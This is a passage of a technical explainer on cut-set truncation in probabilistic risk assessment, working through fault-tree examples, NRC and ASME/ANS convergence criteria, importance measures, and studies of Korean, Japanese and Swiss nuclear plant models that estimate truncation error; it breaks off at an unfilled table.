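# Cut-set truncation in probabilistic risk assessment, and what it discards when AI failure probabilities are guesses

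## What cut sets are and why improbable ones are dropped

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a method for estimating how likely a complex system is to suffer a serious accident and identifying which failures would lead to it. Engineers use it for accidents too rare to estimate well from the historical record, such as reactor core meltdowns, which have happened only a handful of times. Pumps, valves and relays fail often enough to leave data, and engineers combine those data with a model of how the parts depend on one another to estimate the risk for the whole plant. Nuclear assessments usually give the total as the core damage frequency (CDF), the expected number of core damage accidents per reactor-year.

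An early and much-cited application was the American Reactor Safety Study of 1975, known as WASH-1400. The nuclear industry adopted the method after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, according to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002). In 1981 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the *Fault Tree Handbook* by Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, which became the standard text. AI risk researchers have since begun to borrow from the method for systems with little or no failure record.

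A large model contains more combinations of failures than a computer can list. Analysts therefore drop any combination whose probability is below a cutoff, which nuclear documents call the truncation limit or truncation value. They apply the cutoff in the same way whether the probability is based on decades of pump tests or on a guess.

### A tree with five events

A fault tree is a diagram that traces an accident back to its causes. The top event is the harm or system failure that the analyst wants to explain, and logic gates connect it to its causes. The output of an AND gate occurs only if all of its inputs occur, and the output of an OR gate occurs if at least one of them does. The basic events at the bottom are single failures or conditions that the analyst does not break down further, each with its own probability. *Fault Trees, Decision Trees, And Binary Decision Diagrams* (Jimenez-Roa,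 Heskes and Stoelinga, 2021) lists the difficulty of collecting data for these events as a limitation of the technique. A guessed event is a basic event for which there are hardly any data and whose probability rests on judgement.

Suppose a fault tree has five basic events, and its top event occurs if A and B both happen, if A, C and D all happen, or if E happens alone. Each of these combinations is a cut set. A, B and C together would also cause the top event, but C is unnecessary, so that combination is not minimal and the analyst discards it. In practice, "cut set" nearly always means a minimal cut set, which would no longer cause the top event if any of its events were removed.

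Let A and B each have a probability of 0.01, C and D 0.001, and E 0.00001. If the events are independent, the probability of a cut set is the product of the probabilities in it. (The notation 1e-4 stands for 0.0001, and so on.)

| Cut set | Probability | Share of the sum |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | 0.01 × 0.01 = 1e-4 | 90.9% |
| E | 1e-5 | 9.1% |
| A, C, D | 0.01 × 0.001 × 0.001 = 1e-8 | 0.009% |

The three add up to 1.1001e-4. This is slightly too high because it double-counts cases where two cut sets occur together; the exact figure is about 1.10009e-4. Vesely and colleagues still recommend the simple sum because, for totals below 0.1, it generally comes within 10% of the true value and errs on the high side.

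A cutoff of 1e-7 removes the cut set of A, C and D, whose probability is lower than that. The remaining cut sets, called the retained list, are A with B, and E alone, and their probabilities total 1.1e-4. The truncation error, which is the part of the top event's probability lost with the dropped cut set, is 1e-8, or about 0.009% of the total.

In real fault trees, too, a few cut sets often account for nearly all of the total probability. The handbook's example is a tank that a pump can burst if the pump's control relays fail. Two single failures, of the tank (5e-6) and of one relay (3e-5), make up nearly all of the total. The other three cut sets are pairs of failures, all involving the pressure switch, and together they contribute less than 0.05%.

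### Why nobody lists everything

Suppose a plant has six redundant trains, parallel sets of equipment any one of which can do the job, and each train can fail in 20 ways. The function is lost only if all six fail, so each cut set combines one failure mode from each train. The 120 basic events therefore produce 20⁶, or 64 million, cut sets. Vesely and colleagues report a real fault tree with 299 basic events, 324 gates and more than 64 million cut sets. They add that the number of events and gates is a very poor guide to the number of cut sets, so an analyst may not know in advance whether a tree is tractable.

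The first computer program for finding cut sets, PREP (1970), could test single events, then pairs, then triples and so on, to see which caused the top event. This took too much computer time for large trees. MOCUS, which Fussell and Vesely proposed in 1972, systematically expanded the gates instead of testing combinations. *Toward an efficient implementation of the MOCUS algorithm* (Rauzy, 2003) describes it as the core of many fault-tree tools. The faster algorithm did not shorten the lists of cut sets. The Reactor Safety Study kept only cut sets of one or two events when it calculated independent failures, and examined larger ones only for causes that could affect several components at once.

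That cutoff was on the number of events in a cut set, which depends only on the structure of the tree. A cutoff on probability needs a probability for every basic event before solving starts, and if one of those is a guess, revising it may change which cut sets are kept.

Probability has nevertheless become the usual criterion for dropping cut sets. Jung, Yang and Ha (2004), in *Development of Measures for the Truncation Uncertainty in Fault Tree Analysis*, call truncation common practice for large trees and say analysts choose the limit "subjectively or heuristically". One alternative is to encode the fault tree as a binary decision diagram (BDD), which gives the tree's exact probability without listing cut sets, but the diagram can itself grow exponentially with the number of events.

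### How a solver expands the tree

MOCUS works down from the top event. It keeps a set of lists, each of which will become a cut set, and replaces every gate in them with that gate's inputs. PTC's *MOCUS*, a software vendor's help page, gives the two replacement rules: an OR gate turns one list into several, one for each input, while an AND gate makes the existing list longer. With the cutoff at 1e-7, the solver processes the five-event tree as follows.

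1. It begins with a single list that contains only the top event. The top event is an OR gate with three inputs, so three lists take its place: one for the gate "A and B", one for the gate "A, C and D", and one for E.
2. The gate "A and B" is an AND gate, so its list grows to A, B. No gates remain in it. The product is 1e-4, and the solver keeps it. It keeps E as well, at 1e-5.
3. The last list grows to A, C, D. As the events enter, the product falls from 0.01 to 1e-5 and then to 1e-8. That is below the cutoff, and the solver discards the list.
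4. The solver compares the surviving lists and deletes any that contains the whole of a shorter one. Here there is nothing to delete.

The solver saves work by discarding combinations before they are complete. In the six-train example, suppose every failure mode has a probability of 0.001 and the solver opens one train at a time with a cutoff of 1e-10. After three trains it holds 8,000 partial combinations at 1e-9 each. The fourth train turns them into 160,000 combinations at 1e-12, all below the cutoff. The solver discards them all, so it never opens the last two trains or generates the 64 million complete cut sets.

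Dropping a partial combination below the cutoff is safe for each combination taken individually. Each event added later has a probability of at most 1, so it cannot raise the product, and any resulting cut set will also be below the cutoff.

The guarantee has two conditions. The first is that every remaining factor must be a probability, so it cannot exceed 1. A nuclear accident sequence starts with an initiating event, such as a loss of outside power, whose value is a frequency per year and can exceed 1. SAPHIRE, the NRC's PRA program, therefore divides the cutoff by the initiating event's frequency before it expands anything. *Systems Analysis Programs for Hands-on Integrated Reliability Evaluations (SAPHIRE) Version 8* (Smith and Wood, 2011) documents the program.

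The other condition is independence. If C and D always fail together, the probability of both failing is 0.001, not 0.000001, and a solver that multiplies their probabilities will discard a combination a thousand times more likely than it calculated. *Various Ways to Quantify BDMPs* (Bouissou, Khan and colleagues, 2020) covers systems whose parts are repaired during the accident, so the value of a cut set is no longer a simple product. For these systems, the solver needs a deliberately high estimate for every partial combination before it can apply the cutoff.

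SAPHIRE also applies two shortcuts before any expansion, both described in the NRC technical reference. If a basic event's probability is below the cutoff, the program sets the event to FALSE, meaning it cannot happen, and prunes the tree accordingly. With a cutoff of 1e-11, the program therefore removes an event with a guessed probability of 1e-12 before checking any combinations of events.

The other shortcut applies to a branch of the tree in which no event or gate occurs twice. The program works up the branch, multiplying the inputs at each AND gate and taking the largest input at each OR gate. The result is the most that the branch can contribute to the probability of any one cut set. If it is below the cutoff, the program drops the whole branch.

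### A bound on each cut set, none on the sum

The points above concern individual cut sets, but the top event's probability depends on all of them together. In the six-train example, if every failure mode has a probability of 0.001, each complete cut set has a probability of 1e-18. A cutoff of 1e-15, which looks very cautious for such a system, removes all of them. Their probabilities sum to 64 million × 1e-18 = 6.4e-11, which is 64,000 times the cutoff, but the calculated probability of failure is zero because no cut sets remain.

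The shortcut that uses the largest input takes 0.001, the largest of 20 equal inputs, at each train's OR gate. At the AND gate above, it multiplies six of these to get 1e-18, which is the correct probability for the most probable cut set. It misses the system total of 6.4e-11 because it doesn't add the inputs at each OR gate. Adding them gives 0.02 for each train, and 0.02 to the sixth power is 6.4e-11. For this tree, then, bounding the sum takes no more computation than bounding the largest member. Bounding the sum is harder in a real plant because trains share power supplies and cooling water. A shared failure counts once in a cut set, but multiplying the trains' totals would count it several times and make the result too small.

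Rounding can lose the same probability even without a cutoff. By default, SAPHIRE multiplies together the probabilities that each cut set does not occur and subtracts the product from 1. The NRC reference warns that for cut sets with probabilities of about 1e-15, the computer rounds "1 minus the probability" to exactly 1. With 64 million cut sets at 1e-18 each, the default formula would return zero even with the complete list in memory. The reference recommends adding the probabilities instead in such cases.

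Vesely and colleagues wrote in their 1981 handbook that once a program has reduced the tree in this way, "it is impossible to determine the total failure probability discarded". A solver that drops a partial combination never counts the complete ones that would have followed from it. This was true of the cut-set programs of the time, but the same handbook describes two programs of other kinds, GO and WAM-BAM, that calculated the top event's probability directly, pruned improbable paths and kept a running total of what they had pruned. Nuclear analysts who work with cut sets mostly rely on a convergence check, in which they recalculate with lower and lower cutoffs until the result hardly changes.

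The amount of probability lost to truncation varies with the model. Bouissou and colleagues solved a model of a French nuclear plant's emergency power supply with and without a cutoff, using 81 basic events and invented but realistic failure rates. Without a cutoff, the solver found 467,474 cut sets and a failure probability of 1.35e-4 in 19 seconds. With a cutoff of 1e-10, it kept 1,187 cut sets and arrived at 1.34e-4 in one second. A quarter of one per cent of the cut sets thus accounted for about 99% of the total probability. If each of the more than 466,000 dropped cut sets had been just under 1e-10, together they could have added up to 4.7e-5, a third of the total. In this model they came to only about 1e-6, but the full list was needed to establish that.

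### Two measures of importance

Besides calculating the total probability, analysts usually rank the basic events to decide which equipment deserves testing, backup or better data. They calculate this ranking from the retained cut sets, using two standard measures. *Cut Set Analysis* (Weglian, 2026), a tutorial from the Electric Power Research Institute, defines both measures using three values of the top event's probability: the baseline, the value if the basic event is impossible, and the value if it is certain.

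- Fussell-Vesely importance (FV) = (baseline − value with the event impossible) / baseline. It is the share of the total that comes from cut sets containing the event.
- Risk Achievement Worth (RAW) = value with the event certain / baseline. It measures how many times larger the total becomes if the event is sure to happen. SAPHIRE's name for it is the risk increase ratio.

In the five-event tree, the only cut set containing event C has a probability of 1e-8, so the FV of C is 1e-8 / 1.1001e-4, or 0.009%. If C is certain to occur, that cut set requires only A and D, and its probability rises to 1e-5. The total becomes 1.2e-4, so the RAW of C is 1.2e-4 / 1.1001e-4, or 1.09.

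An event can have a very low FV but a considerable RAW, because FV includes the event's own probability and RAW replaces it with 1. The pressure switch in the handbook's tank example has a failure probability of 1e-4 and an FV of 0.05%. But if the switch is certain to fail, any of three other single failures will burst the tank, and the total rises to 5.6 times the baseline.

A cutoff of 1e-7 removes all three pairs that contain the pressure switch, so the switch no longer appears in the results. Calculated from the remaining cut sets, its FV is zero and its RAW is 1, the values for a component that has no effect on the accident's probability. Weglian advises that after truncation an analyst may need to solve the model again with the event's probability set to 1, especially for low-probability events. In the tank example, this restores the RAW of 5.6 because, with the switch certain to fail,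 the three pairs become single failures with probabilities of at least 3e-5, well above the cutoff.

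## The American rule for showing that a cutoff is low enough

A convergence check needs a criterion for when analysts may stop lowering the cutoff. The NRC's *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Risk-Informed Activities* (2020), better known as Regulatory Guide 1.200, sets out what the agency expects of a PRA. Plant owners rely on it when they request a decision based partly on a PRA, such as a licence change.

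The guide is not binding, and an owner may use another method if it gives the NRC enough basis for its findings. But if an owner follows the guide, the NRC skips the in-depth review of the underlying model and concentrates on the key assumptions and the problems that peer reviewers have raised.

### The guide and the standard

In the main text, the NRC asks analysts to choose a cutoff that eliminates no significant accident sequence or contributor. (An accident sequence is one path from an initiating event to core damage, defined by which safety functions work and which fail. It usually contains many cut sets.) The NRC concludes that they should pick a cutoff at which "the required results are stable with respect to further reduction". A summary table narrows the required results to one, the plant's total CDF. Analysts set the cutoff relative to this CDF, which must stay stable when they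 lower the cutoff further.

The words "relative to the total" matter because CDF varies from plant to plant. A cutoff of 1e-12 per year is 64 million times below a CDF of 6.4e-5, but only 100,000 times below a CDF of 1e-7. The NRC makes a related allowance for new reactor designs whose CDF from internal events is below 1e-6 per year, for which analysts may have to adjust the value at which they screen out initiating events.

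The guide gives no figure for "stable". The figure comes from a standard for nuclear PRAs that the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) and the American Nuclear Society (ANS) publish jointly. The NRC endorses the 2009 edition, with exceptions and clarifications. Hunter, Schroeder and colleagues (2022), in *U.S. NRC Level 3 Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA) Project*, restate the standard's two requirements on cutoffs. QU-B2 requires a cutoff low enough to preserve the dependencies in significant cut sets and sequences, such as a power supply that two pumps share. Under QU-B3, analysts lower the cutoff by a factor of ten at a time until the changes in CDF are shrinking and the last one is below 5%.

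Revision 3 of the guide dates from December 2020. The NRC's list of reactor guides, *Power Reactors (Division 1)*, showed no later revision in August 2025. The NRC's handbook for its own analysts, *Risk Assessment of Operational Events*, was revised in December 2025 and links to Revision 3. ASME and ANS published a new edition of the standard in 2024, but the handbook still cites the 2009 edition.

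### One plant at four cutoffs

Hunter and colleagues applied the criterion to a model of a real American plant with two pressurized-water reactors, as it stood in 2012. The model covers one reactor running at power. It includes accidents that begin with equipment failures or a loss of outside power. Other volumes of the project cover fires, floods and earthquakes. The team solved the model at four cutoffs.

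| Cutoff | CDF per year | Change in CDF | Cut sets | Significant cut sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1e-10 | 6.20e-5 | – | 10,701 | 1,850 |
| 1e-11 | 6.32e-5 | 1.8% | 41,883 | 2,746 |
| 1e-12 | 6.39e-5 | 1.1% | 141,450 | 3,188 |
| 1e-13 | 6.42e-5 | 0.4% | 437,072 | 3,422 |

The changes shrink and all are below 5%, so the model meets QU-B3 comfortably. The team chose a cutoff of 1e-12 because lower cutoffs made the model much slower to solve, and the team still had to add the other hazards and the later stages of an accident.

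The CDF converges even though each step adds more cut sets than the one before. The three steps added about 31,000, 100,000 and 296,000, roughly tripling each time. If the cut sets in each new batch are on average a tenth as probable as those in the last, three times as many of them add only three-tenths as much to the total as the last batch did. The total would stop converging if the number of new cut sets grew tenfold each time the cutoff was lowered by a factor of ten. In this model the gains fell a little less steeply than in the simple calculation above. The second was about 60% of the first, and the third about 36% of the second.

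The last column of the table shows how many cut sets are significant under the standard. A cut set is significant if it is among the most frequent ones that together make up 95% of the CDF, or if it contributes at least 1% alone. At a cutoff of 1e-12, 3,188 cut sets meet this definition, about 2% of the list. The ten largest account for 37% of the CDF.

Lowering the cutoff from its highest value to its lowest raised the CDF by 3.5% and the number of significant cut sets by 85%. The second increase is less serious than it looks, because the 95% mark rises with the total, and the cut sets near that mark are so small that it takes many of them to reach the new one. The extra 1,572 average about 1.3e-9 each, so most were probably already on the list at 1e-10, but outside the first 95%. Because significance is defined relative to the truncated total, the number of significant cut sets can change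 even when a lower cutoff adds no important ones.

Hunter and colleagues report that a cutoff of 1e-12 missed some significant cut sets. Lowering it to 1e-13 added four cut sets to the top 500 and none to the top 200, and they still judged 1e-12 sufficient. Cut sets in the top 500 are far more frequent than 1e-12, so the cutoff alone does not explain why these four were missing. They attribute the omission to their program, which corrects for linked human errors only after applying the cutoff, and estimate that this omits about 1% of the CDF.

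Whole accident sequences are less likely to be lost to truncation. The least frequent one on the team's list of significant sequences has a frequency of about 1.1e-7 per year, roughly 100,000 times the cutoff.

### How much may remain after the last step

A last change below 5% does not mean that less than 5% is missing. Suppose the last step raised the total by g, and each further decade would add r times as much as the decade before it. The steps that the analyst did not take would add g·r, then g·r², then g·r³, and so on. This series sums to g·r/(1−r). With a last gain of 5%, the missing share depends heavily on r:

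| r | Still missing |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.1% |
| 0.5 | 5% |
| 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 45% |

QU-B3 requires only that the changes decrease, so any r below 1 meets that requirement. A model with a last gain just under 5% and an r of 0.9 would pass even though its total was almost a third too low.

An analyst can estimate r by dividing the last gain by the one before it. The missing share is then the square of the last gain, divided by the difference between the last two gains. For the NRC's plant model at 1e-12, this gives 1.1² / (1.8 − 1.1), or 1.7%. That estimate was too high, because the further run at 1e-13 added only 0.4%, and the same formula gives 0.2% for the remainder after that. The accepted cutoff therefore seems to have discarded about 0.6% of what the model would give without one, apart from the human-error problem. The analyst can calculate this small loss from figures that QU-B3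 already requires.

The formula assumes that the gains keep shrinking at a steady rate, but in a fault tree they may not. Suppose the system of six redundant trains, with its 64 million cut sets of 1e-18 each, can also fail because of a single event F with a probability of 1e-10. At cutoffs of 1e-11, 1e-12, 1e-13 and 1e-14, the retained list contains only F and the total stays at 1e-10. An analyst who sees three changes of zero in a row could reasonably stop there. The 64 million cut sets all appear together when the cutoff reaches 1e-18, and the total rises by 64%.

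Plant models rarely change so abruptly, because their failure probabilities span several orders of magnitude and lowering the cutoff adds cut sets gradually, as it did in the NRC's model. A model is more like the six-train case if the analyst has given many events the same round guess.

### A stable total can hide an unstable ranking

The 5% criterion applies to the CDF. The NRC treats a stable CDF as evidence that the cutoff has removed no significant contributor. This is sound for contributors that make up a large share of the CDF, because if the cutoff had removed one, lowering the cutoff would raise the CDF noticeably. But an event with a high RAW may contribute almost nothing to the CDF.

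The burst tank example from the *Fault Tree Handbook* would pass the check immediately, because its total is 3.5e-5 at cutoffs of both 1e-6 and 1e-7. But both cutoffs remove the pressure switch, which has a RAW of 5.6.

The ASME/ANS standard itself counts such events as important. According to Hunter and colleagues, it classes a basic event as significant if its FV is at least 0.005 or its RAW is at least 2. The two measures are linked through the event's own probability, p. If the event becomes certain, the contribution of its cut sets grows by a factor of 1/p, so

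RAW = 1 − FV + FV/p.

So for small p, FV is roughly p × (RAW − 1). An event with a probability of 1e-6 and a RAW of 2 has an FV of about 1e-6.

Suppose the NRC's plant model contained such an event. With a CDF of 6.4e-5, the cut sets that include the event would add up to 6.4e-11. If there were 100 equally likely ones, each would have a frequency of 6.4e-13, and the accepted cutoff of 1e-12 would remove them all. The CDF would fall by 0.0001%. The event would disappear from the results and its RAW would appear as 1, although its true RAW qualifies it as significant. Lowering the cutoff by another factor of ten would restore all 100 cut sets, but a 0.0001% change in CDF gives the analyst no reason to lower it.

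To fix this, analysts can also test the ranking by calculating FV and RAW at each cutoff and checking whether any event crosses a threshold or appears for the first time. They can also solve the model again with a suspect event set to 1, as Weglian advises. The NRC's phrase "the required results" arguably includes the ranking whenever a decision depends on it, for instance when an owner sorts equipment by its importance to safety. However, QU-B3 sets a figure only for the CDF, and the convergence table for the NRC's own model contains no importance measures.

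### The inputs stay the same at every cutoff

A convergence check changes only the cutoff. Every run uses the same probabilities for the basic events, so the check assumes that those probabilities are right. If the event in the last example really has a probability of 0.1 instead of one in a million, its cut sets contribute 6.4e-6 per year, or 10% of the calculated CDF. The check would produce the same reassuring result as before, because every run would use the same wrong probability.

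The NRC relies on other parts of the assessment, not the convergence check, to catch bad inputs. Its guide divides a basic assessment of this kind into seven technical elements. The cutoff belongs to the last, quantification, and two others cover equipment data and human errors. For equipment, the NRC expects analysts to combine the plant's own operating history, where it is good enough, with experience from other plants, and to describe the uncertainty in each estimate. A converged CDF is therefore credible in a nuclear assessment largely because analysts have done this other work.

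Uncertainty about the inputs affects the CDF far more than any change of cutoff in the convergence table. Hunter and colleagues also calculated how the CDF varies when the inputs range over their plausible values. The 5th percentile was 1.7e-5 per year and the 95th was 1.6e-4, a ninefold spread, while moving the cutoff by a factor of 1,000 changed the CDF by 3.5%. Programs usually make this kind of calculation using only the cut sets that survived truncation at the best estimates. A cut set that the solver dropped because one of its inputs had a low best estimate therefore stays out, even in the trials where that input is high.

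The most frequent cut set in the model, which accounts for 9.5% of the CDF, depends on one of these poorly known inputs. In it, all six pumps that supply the plant's cooling water fail from a common cause, and the seals of the reactor coolant pumps then fail. The frequency of the six-pump failure, about 3e-5 per year, comes from a record of only 15 common-cause events in which pumps stopped running. One of the 15 actually involved three pumps, and the others involved two or were only assumed to have affected more. The analysts had to extrapolate from these events to six pumps, and they call the result highly uncertain. If the true frequency were ten times higher, the CDF would nearly double.

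At 6.1e-6 per year, this cut set is six million times larger than the cutoff, and it would stay on the list even if the estimate were a thousand times lower. Reviewers can therefore see how much depends on the estimate and question it. If an event has a very low estimate and appears only in combination with other failures, the cutoff may remove every cut set that contains it, leaving reviewers nothing on the list to question.

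Analysts also leave out some accidents before the solver starts. The NRC's team screened the pipes through which reactor coolant could escape outside the containment building, and dropped those with three isolation valves because all three were so unlikely to fail together. It did not explicitly consider a common cause that could disable all three. Hunter and colleagues acknowledge that the rule may have removed paths whose frequency is not negligible. Lowering the cutoff cannot restore these paths because they were never in the model. The team still expects them to add little to the CDF, because most have valves of different types and at least one other means of limiting the accident.

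## Ulchin Units 3 and 4: how much the dropped cut sets add up to

A convergence check can show that the total has stopped rising, but it does not measure how much frequency the cutoff has removed. The consultant K.N. Fleming raised this problem in the NRC's *Issues and Recommendations for Advancement of PRA Technology in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (2003), a review for the agency's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. He criticized programs that link the fault trees of several safety systems into one large tree. These programs drop cut sets before they finish simplifying the tree, so the analyst never learns how much frequency was lost. Analysts can calculate upper bounds on the loss, but Fleming wrote that these are often "too large to dismiss".

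Every cut set that grows from a partial combination requires that combination to occur, so the loss cannot exceed the sum of the probabilities of the partial combinations that the solver discards. In the six-train system, with a cutoff of 1e-10, the solver discards 160,000 partial combinations at 1e-12 each, which gives a bound of 1.6e-7. The true loss is 6.4e-11, so the bound is 2,500 times too high.

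The size of the truncation error matters when a plant owner asks the NRC to approve a change. The NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.174 treats an increase in CDF of less than 1e-6 per year as very small. At a plant with a CDF of 2e-5 per year, an increase of 1e-6 is 5% of the total, which is also the most that the last step of a convergence check may add. Fleming warned that analysts may struggle to show that the truncation error is small compared with such guidelines.

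### Three classes of cut sets

Jung and colleagues at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute found a way to measure part of the loss directly and estimate the rest. They presented it at a conference in 2004 and published a journal version, *Development of measures to estimate truncation error in fault tree analysis* (2005). They wrote that earlier methods had overestimated the error.

Their program, FTREX, first looks for modules, which are parts of the tree whose events occur nowhere else. It solves each module separately and replaces it with a single event, to which it gives the probability of the module's most probable cut set. It then solves the shortened tree, and finally expands the modules in the combinations that have survived. Because the program applies the cutoff both before and during this expansion, every cut set falls into one of three classes:

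- retained cut sets, whose probabilities add up to P;
- cut sets that the program drops when it expands the modules, which add up to D;
- cut sets that it never generates, because it dropped the combination they would have come from. These add up to U.

The exact total is P + D + U. The program can calculate P and D, but not U.

Suppose a combination consists of event A, with a probability of 0.002, and two modules. Each module fails if any one of three events occurs, with probabilities of 0.01, 0.004 and 0.004. The program gives each module a probability of 0.01, so the combination has a value of 2e-7 and survives a cutoff of 1e-7. Expanding it produces nine cut sets. The program keeps the one with a probability of 2e-7 and drops the other eight, four at 8e-8 and four at 3.2e-8. The dropped cut sets add up to 4.48e-7, more than twice what remains.

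We can sum the eight dropped cut sets without listing them. The three events in each module add up to 0.018, so all nine cut sets together come to 0.002 × 0.018 × 0.018, or 6.48e-7. Subtracting the retained 2e-7 gives D.

Jung and colleagues use D as a lower bound on the truncation error. To approximate the whole error, they add ΔP, the amount by which P rose when the analyst last lowered the cutoff by a factor of ten:

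- lower bound = D, or D / (P + D) as a share of the total;
- approximation = D + ΔP, or (D + ΔP) / (P + D + ΔP) as a share of the total.

The paper's illustration seems to undercount D. One combination in it expands into 36 cut sets, of which one survives, but the paper counts only 12 of the other 35 as dropped. These are the 12 that contain none of the modules' most probable events. A sum over these alone would still be a lower bound, but a weaker one.

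ΔP is large enough to cover all the later steps if each step adds no more than half as much as the one before. If the gains shrink more slowly, ΔP is too small by itself, and the approximation is high enough only if D makes up the difference.

Both measures fail in the earlier example of six redundant trains and a single event F. Each train is a module, and the program drops the combination of all six before expanding any of them, so it never generates any of the 64 million cut sets. D, ΔP, the lower bound and the approximation are all zero as the cutoff falls from 1e-11 to 1e-14, although 39% of the total is missing.

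### The results for the Korean plant

Jung and colleagues tested the measures on a single large fault tree for the CDF of Ulchin Units 3 and 4, two South Korean reactors whose owner had completed a PRA in 1997. As they lowered the cutoff from 1e-8 to 1e-15, the number of cut sets grew by several orders of magnitude, but the CDF stayed between 1.6e-5 and 2.4e-5 per year. Even the highest cutoff therefore removed no more than a third of the CDF.

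The approximation behaved like an upper bound on the true error in this model. To keep the error under 1%, the cutoff must be below 1e-11 if the error is estimated with the lower bound, or below 1e-13 if it is estimated with the approximation.

An analyst who wants to be confident that less than 1% is missing should use the second figure. A lower bound of 1% leaves out every cut set that the program never generated, so the actual loss may be larger. Lowering the truncation limit can greatly increase the number of cut sets to process. In the NRC's model of an American plant, going from 1e-11 to 1e-13 multiplied the number by ten.

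Calculating all the measures took less than 0.2 seconds, so an analyst who has already solved the model has little reason to leave them out. But the measures describe only the total. Jung and colleagues also counted how many basic events had an FV above 0.005 or a RAW above 2 at each cutoff. At the higher cutoffs, RAW was significantly too low, and the count missed events that were important at a lower cutoff.

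### Estimating the loss by random sampling

A computer may be unable to list every cut set in a large fault tree, but it can quickly check whether a given combination of basic events causes the top event. Choi and Cho (2005), in *Evaluation of Truncation Error in Minimal Cut Set-Based Fault Tree Analysis*, use this to estimate the truncation error without finding the missing cut sets.

For each sample, the program randomly selects which basic events occur, according to their probabilities. It then checks whether the top event occurs in the full tree and whether any retained cut set has occurred. If the top event occurs without a retained cut set, the cutoff has removed the cut set that caused it. The fraction of samples in which this happens is the estimated truncation error.

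The program can skip the second check for many samples. It multiplies the probabilities of all the basic events that occurred in the sample. If the product is above the cutoff, any cut set made up of those events has a probability at least as high, so it must be on the retained list.

Choi and Cho tested the method on a tree with 613 gates and 677 basic events, using 100 million samples at each cutoff. The last column of the table follows from their error estimates.

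| Cutoff | Retained cut sets | Total from retained list | Estimated truncation error | Samples showing a loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1e-8 | 230 | 2.4164e-4 | 2.01e-6 | 201 |
| 1e-10 | 2,245 | 2.4407e-4 | 6e-8 | 6 |
| 1e-12 | 12,201 | 2.4420e-4 | 2e-8 | 2 |
| 1e-14 | 51,321 | 2.4420e-4 | 1e-8 | 1 |
| 1e-15 | 103,170 | 2.4420e-4 | 0 | 0 |

With a cutoff of 1e-8, the list had only 230 cut sets and missed about 0.8% of the total, according to the sampled estimate. The loss appears slightly larger when calculated from the retained totals. Lowering the cutoff to 1e-15 added 2.56e-6, which is a quarter more than the sampled estimate and above its 95% limit of 2.24e-6, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. If the retained totals are simple sums, part of the difference may come from counting overlaps between cut sets twice.

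At 1e-15, none of the 100 million samples showed a loss, and Choi and Cho give both the estimate and its 95% limit as zero. The 95% limit should be about 3e-8, because a loss with that probability has a 5% chance of never appearing in that many samples. That is still only about 0.01% of the total.

The importance measures changed more than the total. When Choi and Cho corrected the results obtained with a 1e-8 cutoff for truncation, the RAW of one event rose from 8.5 to 11.1, moving it from third to first among the six events they list. The RAW of two other events rose by only about 2%.

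The largest of these corrections depends on very few samples. The event has a probability of 3.4e-4, and the published figures imply that only about 22 of the 100 million samples showed a loss involving it. The problem is worse for less probable events. If an event has a probability of 1e-6 and a true RAW of 2, and the cutoff has removed all its cut sets, the analyst would need about four billion samples in a tree with this total to expect one in which the event caused a loss. Random sampling can therefore confirm that the total is nearly complete, but it is a poor way to find an important event with a very low estimated probability.

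Lee and Cho (2009), in *Incorporation of Truncation Errors in Auxiliary Feed Water System PSA by CUTREE*, applied the method to a backup cooling-water system at another Korean plant, Kori Units 3 and 4. The system's failure probability levelled off at a cutoff of about 1e-11. Adding the estimated truncation error gave nearly the same value with higher cutoffs and far fewer cut sets. The correction also changed some events' rankings by both FV and RAW.

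### Comparing truncated results with exact ones

Fleming suggested that BDDs might be the longer-term solution. A BDD describes the tree as a series of yes-or-no tests on its basic events. For the five-event tree used earlier, it can begin with E. If E occurs, the top event occurs. If E does not, the next test is A, because both remaining cut sets need it. If A occurs, B is enough to cause the top event, and without B, both C and D must occur. Using each letter for the event's probability, the total is

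E + (1 − E) × A × [B + (1 − B) × C × D] = 1.10009e-4.

This figure is exact. It includes the cut set of A, C and D, which a cutoff of 1e-7 removes, and it counts nothing twice because the paths through the tests are mutually exclusive.

The number of tests does not have to grow with the number of cut sets. For the six redundant trains, the diagram checks the 20 failure modes of one train in turn and moves to the next train as soon as it finds one that has occurred. It covers 64 million cut sets with 120 tests. The exact probability is 6.05e-11, slightly less than the sum of the cut-set probabilities, 6.4e-11.

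*Can We Trust PSA?* (Epstein and Rauzy, 2010; first published in a journal in 2005) describes one of the first comparisons between truncated and exact results for a large nuclear model. PSA, or probabilistic safety assessment, is another name for PRA. The model covered a loss of outside power at a Japanese plant and had 181 accident sequences. Epstein presented the comparison's figures to a subcommittee of the NRC's advisory committee, and they appear in the NRC's *Official Transcript of Proceedings* (2007).

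The conventional program underestimated the frequencies of 53 sequences, nine of them by 50% to 100%, and overestimated the frequencies of 128. The ranking of the sequences by frequency also changed.

Truncation explains only the results that were too low. Conventional programs also make two approximations that raise the result. They often ignore, or only roughly account for, the safety systems that succeed in an accident sequence, and they count overlapping cut sets more than once. Epstein and Rauzy give the example of a system that fails if any three of its six parts fail, where each part has a 0.1 probability of failing. The probabilities of the 20 combinations of three parts add up to 0.02, but the exact probability that the system fails is 0.01585.

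The comparison also does not show how much the errors matter for the plant as a whole. John Stetkar, a member of the subcommittee, asked Epstein whether the largest errors were in sequences of very low frequency, but Epstein could not remember. If a sequence's frequency is close to the cutoff, truncation can remove most of it without much effect on the CDF. Epstein and Rauzy caution against drawing definitive conclusions from one model.

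They found smaller problems in the component rankings than in the sequence frequencies. Borgonovo, who used their results to study importance measures in *Differential, Criticality and Birnbaum Importance Measures* (2006), still called the discrepancies notable.

Epstein and Rauzy also describe a hypothetical case in which an analyst keeps a thousand cut sets of 1e-9 each and drops a million of about 1e-11 each. The kept cut sets add up to 1e-6 and the dropped ones to about 1e-5, so the true risk is about eleven times the calculated one. A convergence check would reveal this error once the analyst lowered the cutoff below 1e-11. The example is a good reason to run the check, but it isn't evidence that results that pass it are wrong by a factor of ten.

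A Swiss comparison used a much lower cutoff relative to the result. Nusbaumer (2007), in *Analytical Solutions of Linked Fault Tree Probabilistic Risk Assessments*, solved parts of the Leibstadt nuclear plant model both ways, with a cut-set cutoff of 1e-14.

| Part of the plant | Basic events | Probability from cut sets | Exact probability | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
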